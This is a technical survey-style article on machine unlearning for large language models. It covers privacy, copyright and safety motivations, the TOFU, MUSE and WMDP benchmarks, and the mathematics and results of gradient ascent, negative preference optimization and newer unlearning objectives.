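# Unlearning methods for large language models

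## What it means for a language model to unlearn something

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that knowledge might be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can always train a new model without the offending documents, but current models are so large that retraining for every request would cost far too much. Unlearning methods are meant to be cheaper. Most adjust the existing model, and some only control its inputs and outputs. All of them must preserve the model's other abilities.

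*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces unlearning to work more than two decades old on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. Since about 2016, experts and policymakers have offered it as a way to comply with the European "right to be forgotten". Because a language model can write almost anything, while a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, people now want unlearning to suppress particular content in the output as well as remove the effect of particular training data. Bogen and colleagues argue that these are different goals and that much confusion comes from treating them as one.

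### Why a fact has no row of its own

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for it, the activation. At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) has the usual notation: for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, a model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole answer the probability

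$$p(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The prediction loss is $\ell(y\mid x;\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)$, which is small when the model finds the answer likely. Training lowers this loss. For each batch of text, the training program works out which way to nudge each weight to make the right tokens a little more probable.

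For the unlearning benchmark *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors, including Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction. When a model trains on a sentence about Montenegro's genre, the update makes "Historical" more likely after her name. The update shifts a great many weights, which also help the model with other novelists, Spanish surnames and English grammar, and later updates shift them again. An administrator could delete Montenegro's row from a database, but Bogen and colleagues make the general point that there is no way to cleanly find and delete one training example in a model. Deleting the example from the training data is easy, but it only affects models trained afterward.

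### Three reasons to unlearn, and two goals

The first demands for unlearning concerned privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as datasets, though Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. A second set of demands concerned copyright and came from authors and newspapers who have sued AI companies over the use of their work. A third concerned safety, because a model that lacks hazardous knowledge can't pass it on, even to a user who gets around its refusals.

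In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) divide these cases into removing the influence of data and removing a capability, which have different ideal outcomes. They consider removing influence crucial for intellectual property, and removing a capability the more practical target for safety.

When the goal is to remove the influence of data, the ideal result is a model retrained in the same way without that data. Exact unlearning means matching this retrained model perfectly. Because training involves chance, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the match over distributions. The unlearning procedure must produce each possible set of weights as often as retraining would, so agreement on a list of test prompts is not enough. SISA training, described in *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026),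 achieves exact unlearning by splitting the data into shards and training a sub-model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that used the data. But it needs a special training pipeline and a lot of storage, and it can't be applied to a model already trained the ordinary way. Almost all work on language models therefore aims for approximate unlearning instead.

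The goal of unlearning a capability is that the model can no longer perform it. The retrained model often can't even be defined in this case, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Retraining also might not remove the capability. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman, which might still produce something that looks like him because generative models combine and extend what they learn.

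The two goals can conflict. Suppose an unlearned model assigns sentences about Montenegro a far lower probability than a model that had never encountered the name. That is acceptable to a safety team, if a bit crude, but it fails a privacy request because the abnormal score reveals that Montenegro was once in the training data.

### The objective that most methods share

Most methods that change the weights start from two collections of text. The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ holds the examples that specify what the model should lose, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ holds examples of what it should keep. In theory the retain set is all the rest of the training data. In practice it is a sample, typically some material close to the target plus some general knowledge. The method then searches for weights that solve

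$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The forget loss $L_{\text{forget}}$ falls as the model loses the forget set, the retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ stays low as long as the model keeps the retain set, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much the second matters against the first. (Some papers, among them *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), put a minus sign in front of the forget term, because they use it for the prediction error itself.)

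The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage to the retain set counts against forgetting. In a made-up example, the forget set is one question about Montenegro's genre and the retain set is one question about another author's. The original model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, a prediction loss of 0.11. The forget loss is the prediction loss with its sign flipped, as in gradient ascent, the simplest method. Suppose an update cuts the probability of Montenegro's answer to 0.01 but also lowers that of the other author's to 0.5. The forget loss goes from −0.11 to −4.61 and the retain loss from 0.11 to 0.69. With $\lambda=1$, the total loss falls from 0 to −3.91, so the objective favors the update despite the damage to the retain set. With $\lambda=10$, the total rises from 0.95 to 2.33, so reducing it requires a different update.

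The retain loss need not be the prediction loss. A common alternative uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. One of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tried takes $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the model undergoing unlearning, on retain-set text. This holds the whole spread of predictions in place, where the ordinary loss looks only at the one token that comes next in the text.

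Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A KL retain loss applies a small amount of distillation, with the original model as teacher. Other methods use distillation for the forgetting itself, and Lizzo and Heck describe teachers that either were never trained on the forget set or are designed to suppress it.

### How researchers test for forgetting

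*K-Bench* (2026) identifies TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the field's three dominant benchmarks. TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the material, which means training it further on a small dataset, and then test whether a method can remove what the model learned. WMDP tests whether a method can remove knowledge the model already has from its general training.

**TOFU** (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. Because the authors are fictional, experimenters know that a model learned about them only from this dataset. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "whispers", so Maini and colleagues specified attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, and 40,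 200 or 400 questions). Retraining takes little compute here because only the fine-tuning has to run again.

TOFU measures forgetting with the truth ratio. For each question, it divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length. A model that has learned Montenegro's genre gives "Romance" a much lower probability than "Historical Fiction", so its ratio is low. A model that wasn't trained on the name should favor one over the other less. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value is the forget quality. A high value means the test detects no clear difference between the two models, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful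 forgetting. For the original model on the 10 percent task, Maini and colleagues got about $2\times10^{-19}$.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so a gap that the test would easily detect with 400 questions can go undetected with 40. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between the 1 percent and 10 percent tasks.

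The other axis is model utility. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictional authors, real authors and world facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so that one very low score pulls the result down even when the others are high. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. One weakness is that the test reuses questions from training. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that includes all three benchmarks, switches to paraphrased questions for this reason.

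**MUSE** (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one half from BBC news articles, with 0.8 million tokens to forget, and the other from the Harry Potter books. Three of their six criteria stand for what a data owner would want:

- The model should not continue a passage word for word when given its opening.
- It should not be able to answer questions about the content.
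- Nobody should be able to tell that the text was ever in the training data.

The last of these relies on membership inference, a statistical test that uses a model's loss on a text to infer whether the model was trained on it. MUSE measures how well the test separates forget-set text from text the model never trained on, then compares the result with that of the retrained model. A large difference between the two counts as a leak, whether the model forgot too little or too much.

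The other three criteria address the concerns of the company running the model: performance on the retain set, behaviour as the forget set grows, and behaviour as requests arrive one after another. Lee and colleagues point out that the GDPR's 30-day limit prevents a firm from holding one person's request until another arrives 31 days later.

The Harry Potter half is unusual because its retain set is a fan wiki about the same books. A good method must therefore make the model forget some details, such as what Aunt Petunia says over the frying pan, while preserving others, such as the spell for opening things.

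**WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 four-option questions written by academics and technical consultants. *ICCU* (2026) gives the breakdown as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms a component of dangerous knowledge. An unlearning method is given a forget set of biology papers and GitHub passages, but not the questions. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls to near 25 percent, the level of guessing. The benchmark doesn't compare the model with a retrained one or make any claim about anyone's data. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't take a high score as proof that the model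 is dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. The link between the questions and the forget set looks weaker. According to *SHRED* (2026), only 46 percent of the correct cybersecurity answers share a longish keyword with the supplied text. For biology the figure is 93 percent, but many of the matches in both fields are coincidences of wording. Keyword matching is a crude measure, but a method that removed exactly what the forget set contains would probably leave many cybersecurity questions answerable. A score near 25 percent therefore implies that the forgetting spread well beyond the supplied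 text. Li and colleagues wanted some of that spread because they were looking for methods that generalize from limited samples.

Researchers usually check whether unlearning spread too far with MMLU, a general test of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. A fall in MMLU accuracy after unlearning is the standard measure of lost capability, but it is coarse. If the subjects were all the same size and a model dropped from 60 percent to pure guessing in virology, its overall score would fall by only 0.6 points. The subject-level scores for virology and computer security are more informative than the total.

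Each of the three benchmarks also tests the model through a single output channel and counts the forgetting as done when that channel no longer reveals the information, an approach *K-Bench* criticizes as narrow. The models tested are also small. As late as November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) ran TOFU on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and MUSE and WMDP on models from 2023 with 7 billion weights.

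### Where the approaches part

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 180 papers and found that most methods change the weights after training. These methods differ mainly in what the forget loss acts on. Gradient ascent and the gentler negative preference optimization (NPO) lower the probability of the unwanted text. Another group trains the model to give a different response, such as "I don't know" or the kind of answer an uninformed model would give. Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces inside the network rather than targeting the output.

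Some researchers prefer to find and edit the particular weights that hold a fact, or to calculate the required change to the weights directly. Others are most concerned with relearning, in which further training brings back forgotten knowledge. They build resistance to it into the procedure or distill the model into a new network. A last group leaves the weights unchanged and uses prompts, filters and adjustments to the logits while the model runs. This hardly counts as unlearning by the standard of the retrained model, but it may be enough for a company that only needs its chatbot to stop reciting a novel.

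In choosing an unlearning method, researchers disagree about how broadly to define what a model should forget and how to protect related knowledge as requests keep coming. They also disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights or only stops the model from expressing it, and whether methods developed on short answers still work for models that reason at length or process images.

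## Lowering the probability of unwanted text: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent, the obvious way to make a text less likely, adjusts the weights in small steps as training does, but in the opposite direction. To make a model forget Carmen Montenegro's genre, a developer shows it the question and the correct answer and moves each weight in the direction that raises the prediction loss. The method needs only a forget set and ordinary training code. The developer doesn't have to write replacement answers or find where the network stores the fact, and forgetting ten TOFU authors takes a few passes over 200 questions.

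Another argument for gradient ascent is that the original model learned from both the forget set and the retain set, so undoing the forget set's contribution should leave a model close to the retrained one. Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and colleagues start from this rationale in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which introduced the best-known replacement for gradient ascent.

Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the current weights give an answer, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ for the probability under the original model. The forget loss is the prediction loss with its sign flipped:

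$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set. Nothing here retraces the steps by which the model learned the text. The updates start from the finished weights and head downhill, and the hill has no bottom, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that such an objective gives no incentive to preserve anything from the original model. The result is gibberish, even in the variant called gradient difference (GradDiff), which adds a retain loss.

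### Why gradient ascent collapses

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with a very small model. A classifier has one weight vector $\theta_k$ for each class $k$, scores an input $x$ by $\theta_k\cdot x$, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ with the softmax, the same formula that a language model applies to its logits. If the correct class is $l$, then

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\log p_l=(1-p_l)\,x,\qquad \nabla_{\theta_k}\log p_l=-p_k\,x\quad(k\neq l).$$

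Ordinary training moves along this gradient, and its steps shrink as the factor $1-p_l$ falls. Once the model gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01 and learning nearly stops. Gradient ascent moves against the same gradient, so its steps grow as the probability falls. The factor rises from 0.01 at the start to 0.5 when the probability is one half, and to 0.999 when it is one in a thousand. By then the model has forgotten the example, but until training stops, every step still moves $\theta_l$ by almost the full length of $x$ times the step size.

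In a classifier this small, the drift harms only inputs that resemble $x$, but a language model uses the same weights for all inputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that gradient ascent makes the logits in a transformer's feedforward layers grow without bound, along with the weights and gradients.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the side effects of unlearning in Llama-2-7B while training it to forget 5 percent of TOFU over about 60 steps. At each step they computed the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the loss on other data. Its sign shows whether the step helps or hurts performance on the other data. Gradient ascent hurt that performance about as much as it affected performance on the forget set. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40, and it was greatest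 in the early layers.

They attribute the problem to a factor of $1/p$ in the gradient. Since $\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, the tokens that the model already finds unlikely get the most weight. In a softmax, $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, but the $1/p$ cancels the shrinkage exactly, so gradient ascent doesn't slow down as $p$ falls.

The TOFU curves match the theory's predictions. Zhang and colleagues ran each method on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) and averaged five runs. On the 1 percent task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. On the 5 and 10 percent tasks, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that, while model utility dropped to zero.

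Forget quality compares the model with the retrained one, which answers questions about Montenegro with sensible guesses. It falls as the model loses knowledge because a broken model can no longer make such guesses. A developer could try to stop training when forget quality peaks, but the timing of the peak varied from case to case with no pattern that Zhang and colleagues could find.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the end state. When asked what the parents of the fictional author Takashi Nakamura did for a living, a Llama model with 1 billion weights wrote "always" over and over. The usual measures of how much the model remembered, including the probability of the right answer and its word overlap with the output, were all zero, which by those measures is perfect unlearning.

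### Preference optimization without the preferred answer

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts the brake back. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to fit a chatbot to human preferences. The data for DPO are questions $x$ with two answers each, where a person preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser). The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

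with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each logarithm records how far training has moved an answer from its probability under the starting model, known here as the reference model. The loss falls as the winner pulls ahead of the loser, and it levels off once the gap is wide. A larger $\beta$ makes it level off sooner.

A forget set supplies losers and no winners. One option is to invent winners such as "I don't know", which makes the method a way of teaching new answers. Zhang and colleagues instead delete the winner's term. With $r=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_0(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of new to original probability, what remains is

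$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big].$$

The second form follows because $\sigma(-\beta\log r)=1/(1+r^\beta)$. The loss starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, when $r=1$, and falls toward its lower bound of zero as the answer becomes improbable. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

The 1 inside the logarithm is the whole difference between the two methods. Without it the loss would be $2\log r$, which is gradient ascent at double strength plus a constant. Gradient ascent also reappears when $\beta$ goes to zero. For very small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is about $1+\beta\log r$, so $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is about $\log 2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\log r$, and

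$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[\log r]=L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)-\mathbb{E}[\log p_0(y\mid x)].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the current weights, so in the limit both losses push the model in the same direction.

The gradient shows the brake directly:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

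Gradient ascent has the same formula with $W$ fixed at 1. In NPO, $W$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows $W$ for $\beta=0.1$. Because $r$ compares whole answers, the last column converts it to a per-token value for a 20-token answer.

| $\log r$ | $r^{0.1}$ | Weight $W$ | Average token probability, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
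| −10 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 61% |
| −20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 37% |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 8% |

A 20-token answer reaches a log-ratio of −50 when the probability of each token falls to only about a twelfth of its original value. At that point NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability.

### How fast the model drifts, and what happened on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues proved how much the weight slows things down, in a setting far simpler than a language model. The model is a logistic regression with two possible labels. Gradient descent runs for $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on a forget set of $n_f$ examples. The theorem assumes the following:

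- The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and the examples are linearly independent.
- The examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so that no inner product between two of them exceeds a constant divided by $n_f$.
- The lengths of the inputs and of the starting weight vector stay within fixed bounds, and for NPO the step size is at most 1.

The theorem measures drift by how far the model's scores on the forget set have moved. Under gradient ascent, the drift lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n_f}$, so it grows linearly with the number of steps. Under NPO, it grows like $\sqrt{n_f}\,\log(1+c\,\eta t/n_f)$ for some constant $c$, which is exponentially slower.

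The logarithm comes from the weight $W$. Let $s=\log r$. Once $r$ is small, $W$ scales roughly as $e^{\beta s}$, so suppose that each step lowers $s$ by about that amount. The solution is $s=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta t)$. With $\beta=0.1$, $s$ falls to about −46 after 1,000 steps and only to about −69 after 10,000. If gradient ascent lowered $s$ by one unit per step, it would reach −1,000 and −10,000 at the same points.

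The theorem shows that NPO drifts slowly. Because a logarithm grows without bound, it does not show that NPO converges. It also does not cover the retain set or networks with more than one layer. The practical case for NPO therefore depends on experiments.

On the 5 percent task of TOFU, the variants of NPO were the only methods to raise forget quality above 0.05. On the 10 percent task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to do so while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues plotted every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which favoured gradient ascent. This choice made little difference to NPO, because its forget quality rose to a plateau and stayed there. Models unlearned with NPO also answered questions about the forgotten authors in readable sentences with wrong facts, roughly as a retrained model does.

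The group then tried larger forget sets. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass 0.05 when forgetting 20 and 30 percent of the authors. At 50 percent, its score fell to about 0.001. Raising the weight on the retain loss to 5 brought it past the threshold there too, with utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same for 90 percent. These are strong results for a field that had struggled with 10 percent, but the researchers picked the weights separately for each task and scored forgetting on the questions from the ordinary 10 percent task as a stand-in for the larger sets.

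In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models on the forget set. It grew explosively under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. The retrained model is itself only a moderate distance from the original, so the attempt by some earlier methods to make this divergence as large as possible now seems mistaken.

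### SimNPO and the bias of the reference model

NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to its starting value, not on its current value. If one answer drops from a probability of 0.99 to 0.0099 and another from 0.01 to 0.0001, both have $r=0.01$ and get the same weight. Yet the model will still give the first answer about one time in a hundred, while the second was unlikely to begin with. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) calls this reference model bias.

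Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model on the retain set and half of TOFU's 5 percent forget set, then ran NPO on the whole forget set. NPO failed on the half that the model had learned, where forget quality was 0.00. It appeared to succeed on the half that the model had never seen, with a forget quality of 0.47, although there was nothing to remove.

In a second experiment, NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. This is weaker evidence, since both values are far above 0.05 and the test found no clear difference from the retrained model in either case. A plausible mechanism is that long answers tend to contribute more to each update, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, even though Fan and colleagues argue that long answers are easier to forget. The weight doesn't correct for this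 early on, because $r$ is close to 1 for every answer in the first epoch. NPO is then almost the same as gradient ascent, and Fan and colleagues found that NPO lost more utility in the early epochs than their alternative.

Simply deleting the reference model from the formula for $W$ would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. SimNPO, the alternative that Fan and colleagues propose, instead replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, an idea from a variant of DPO called SimPO:

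$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, which they leave at zero because larger values cost utility. The weight on the gradient becomes

$$W'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta},\qquad q=p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

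where $q$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer. With $\beta=2$, the second fraction is 0.90 when $q$ is 0.9 and 0.02 when $q$ is 0.1. The push now weakens when an answer is improbable in absolute terms, and the factor $1/|y|$ turns the sum over tokens into an average, so that long answers don't dominate.

In the experiment with the half-learned forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves and kept a utility of 0.57, against 0.49 for NPO. On the standard 5 percent task, the gain over NPO was slight. Utility rose from 0.57 to 0.58 and forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, but forget quality is a p-value, and a difference between two p-values this high means little. The result was clearer on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, where the original model scored 67 on questions about the material to keep. After unlearning, Fan and colleagues measured 24 for NPO and 48 for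 SimNPO, which is twice as high but still far below the original.

### The damage that remains

The same loss appears on TOFU, though the overall utility score understates it. In Fan and colleagues' results for the 5 percent task, the word overlap between the model's answers about the retained authors and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.47 after NPO and to 0.54 after SimNPO. Utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 and 0.58 respectively, because the scores on real authors and world facts held up. So most of the damage was to knowledge close to the target.

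Later papers also found that these methods damage what the model should retain. According to *GONE* (2026), standard unlearning with NPO often destroys related facts, such as a person's profession when the target was their birthdate. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on the 10 percent task of TOFU. They rated NPO as adequate on forgetting but not on retained performance. SimNPO also failed on retained performance, and only DPO passed. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP that methods in this family often break the model's writing when a question touches the forgotten subject. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU don't detect this, since the model only has to choose a letter.

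One explanation for over-forgetting is that NPO flattens the logits. The loss lowers the probability of the tokens in the unwanted answer without specifying which tokens should replace them. The model may then give many possible next tokens nearly equal scores, and text sampled from such scores is incoherent. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO for giving no explicit control over the output distribution.

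Incoherent text may be a sign of flattening but doesn't prove it, and the softmax formula from the small classifier suggests a different outcome. When gradient ascent lowers the score of class $l$, it raises the score of every other class in proportion to that class's current probability $p_k$, so the most probable of these gains the most. In a language model, the most probable alternative to an answer is often a paraphrase of it.

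Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and report it for NPO. The original model generates a sentence stating that the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's new output was "She mainly writes in English." This registered as progress on the standard metrics. The example is imperfect because a model with no training data about the author might well produce the same answer. But the mechanism is simple enough that it probably also occurs with facts that are harder to guess.

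There is also evidence that NPO stops too soon. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) found that the average gradient weight drops quickly during training, after which neither the loss nor the amount of extractable text changes much. This drop acts as early stopping and can leave the forgetting incomplete. NPO can still over-forget, because much of the harm to neighbouring facts can occur in the first epoch, when the weight is near 1, and the weight can then fall before the model has forgotten the target.

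*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is the goal of making forgotten answers as unlikely as possible. A model retrained without the forgotten data doesn't give these answers the lowest possible probability, because it can partly work out some of them from the rest of its training. The right probability therefore differs from one question to the next.

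They illustrate this with a question about which book by the fictional author Edward Patrick Sullivan best reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The retrained model gives a plausible invented title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model repeats the word "keen". They scored each response by its log-likelihood under the original model. The original model's answer scored −0.007, the invented title −1.00 and the repeated "keen" −1.50. An objective that rewards low likelihood therefore ranks the repetition above the invented title. NPO's floor limits how strongly the loss lowers likelihood, but the loss is still lowest for the least likely text.

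### Objectives from 2025 and 2026

The smallest fix is to weight each token separately. Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This counteracts the $1/p$ factor in the gradient that causes the collapse. They also proposed a version of NPO that computes a weight for each token. In a 20-token answer about Montenegro's genre, only a few tokens contain the information to be unlearned, and a single weight for the whole answer can't distinguish them from tokens that only serve the grammar.

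They tested weighted gradient ascent and token-wise NPO on the 5 percent task with Llama-2-7B and a KL retain loss. Model utility was 0.63 before unlearning, 0.53 after NPO, 0.64 after weighted gradient ascent and 0.63 after token-wise NPO. Both new methods also left less of the forgotten text extractable than NPO did.

On forget quality, however, token-wise NPO got the same p-value as the model had before any unlearning, while NPO did much better. Token-wise NPO removed the text but brought the model no closer to the retrained one. Wang and colleagues prefer their methods because they preserve more, which is reasonable if the goal is to remove a capability, but a privacy request also requires the model to resemble the retrained one.

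Other proposals specify where the probability should go. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* flattens the logits on forget-set text with a loss that penalizes the gap between their maximum and their average. A small enough gap guarantees that no single token has a high probability. This gives the loss a definite end point, which gradient ascent lacks. However, a retrained model still predicts fluent text, so its logits aren't flat, and full flatness would be over-forgetting when the aim is to imitate retraining.

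Li, Wang and colleagues respond to the squeezing effect by suppressing the paraphrases too. One version of their method adds the model's most probable tokens to the forget target at each position. The other samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and treats them as further forget-set examples. The researchers report a better balance of forgetting and retention than earlier methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. *GONE* instead protects facts close to the target. It keeps the NPO loss and adds a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on those facts.

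Lu and colleagues replace likelihood with a classifier's score as the training target. Before unlearning, they train a small classifier to tell whose data an answer came from. Then they let the model write its own answers and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward, to favour answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the person who asked for deletion. The ideal score is zero for every question, so they don't need to know the right probability for each one. On the question about Sullivan, the original answer scored 0.9998, the invented title 0.006 and the gibberish 0.28, so this objective favours the fluent guess. The method depends heavily on the classifier, which Lu and colleagues admit is only an approximation. Because it was trained to sort answers by owner, it may not always give nonsense a worse score than a sensible guess.

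Another proposal replaces the probability of the answer with a measure of statistical dependence. At each position a language model condenses the text so far into a final activation, and from this it predicts the next token. To recite a memorized sentence, the activation has to carry information about what comes next. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk train the model to remove that information. Their method, PINT, takes $m$ positions from the forget set and minimizes

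$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\,\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between the activations at each pair of positions, $L$ has a 1 where two positions share the same next token and a 0 elsewhere, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when similar activations tend to precede the same token. With suitable measures of similarity, the quantity it estimates is zero only if activation and next token are independent. A retain loss keeps the final activations on other text close to those of the original model.

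The researchers connect this to memorization with a theorem. Let EM be the share of forget-set positions at which the model's top prediction is the true next token, and let $\text{EM}_\perp$ be the share it would get right against tokens drawn at random from the forget set, about 0.01 on TOFU. Then

$$\text{EM}-\text{EM}_\perp\;\le\;C_\theta\sqrt{\text{HSIC}},$$

where $C_\theta$ is larger when the model's predictions change abruptly between similar activations. The bound would be worthless if $C_\theta$ grew as fast as HSIC shrank. Shkabrii and colleagues computed it for models with up to 7 billion weights and found that this never happened. In eight test settings, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and utility. They compared methods over a range of forgetting strengths, which is fairer than picking one version of each.

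Gradient ascent specifies a direction for changing the model but no end point. PINT's end point is activations that are independent of the next token, which would remove too much if taken literally. A model that fully reached it would be right only about 1 percent of the time on the forgotten TOFU answers, while a retrained model would still predict "was" and "a" from ordinary grammar. In the paper's simplified example, the unlearned model misses "florist", "game" and "developer" but predicts the other six of nine tokens correctly, which is close to the desired result. It stops there because the retain loss and a manually set forgetting strength limit the unlearning.

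## Teaching the model a different answer

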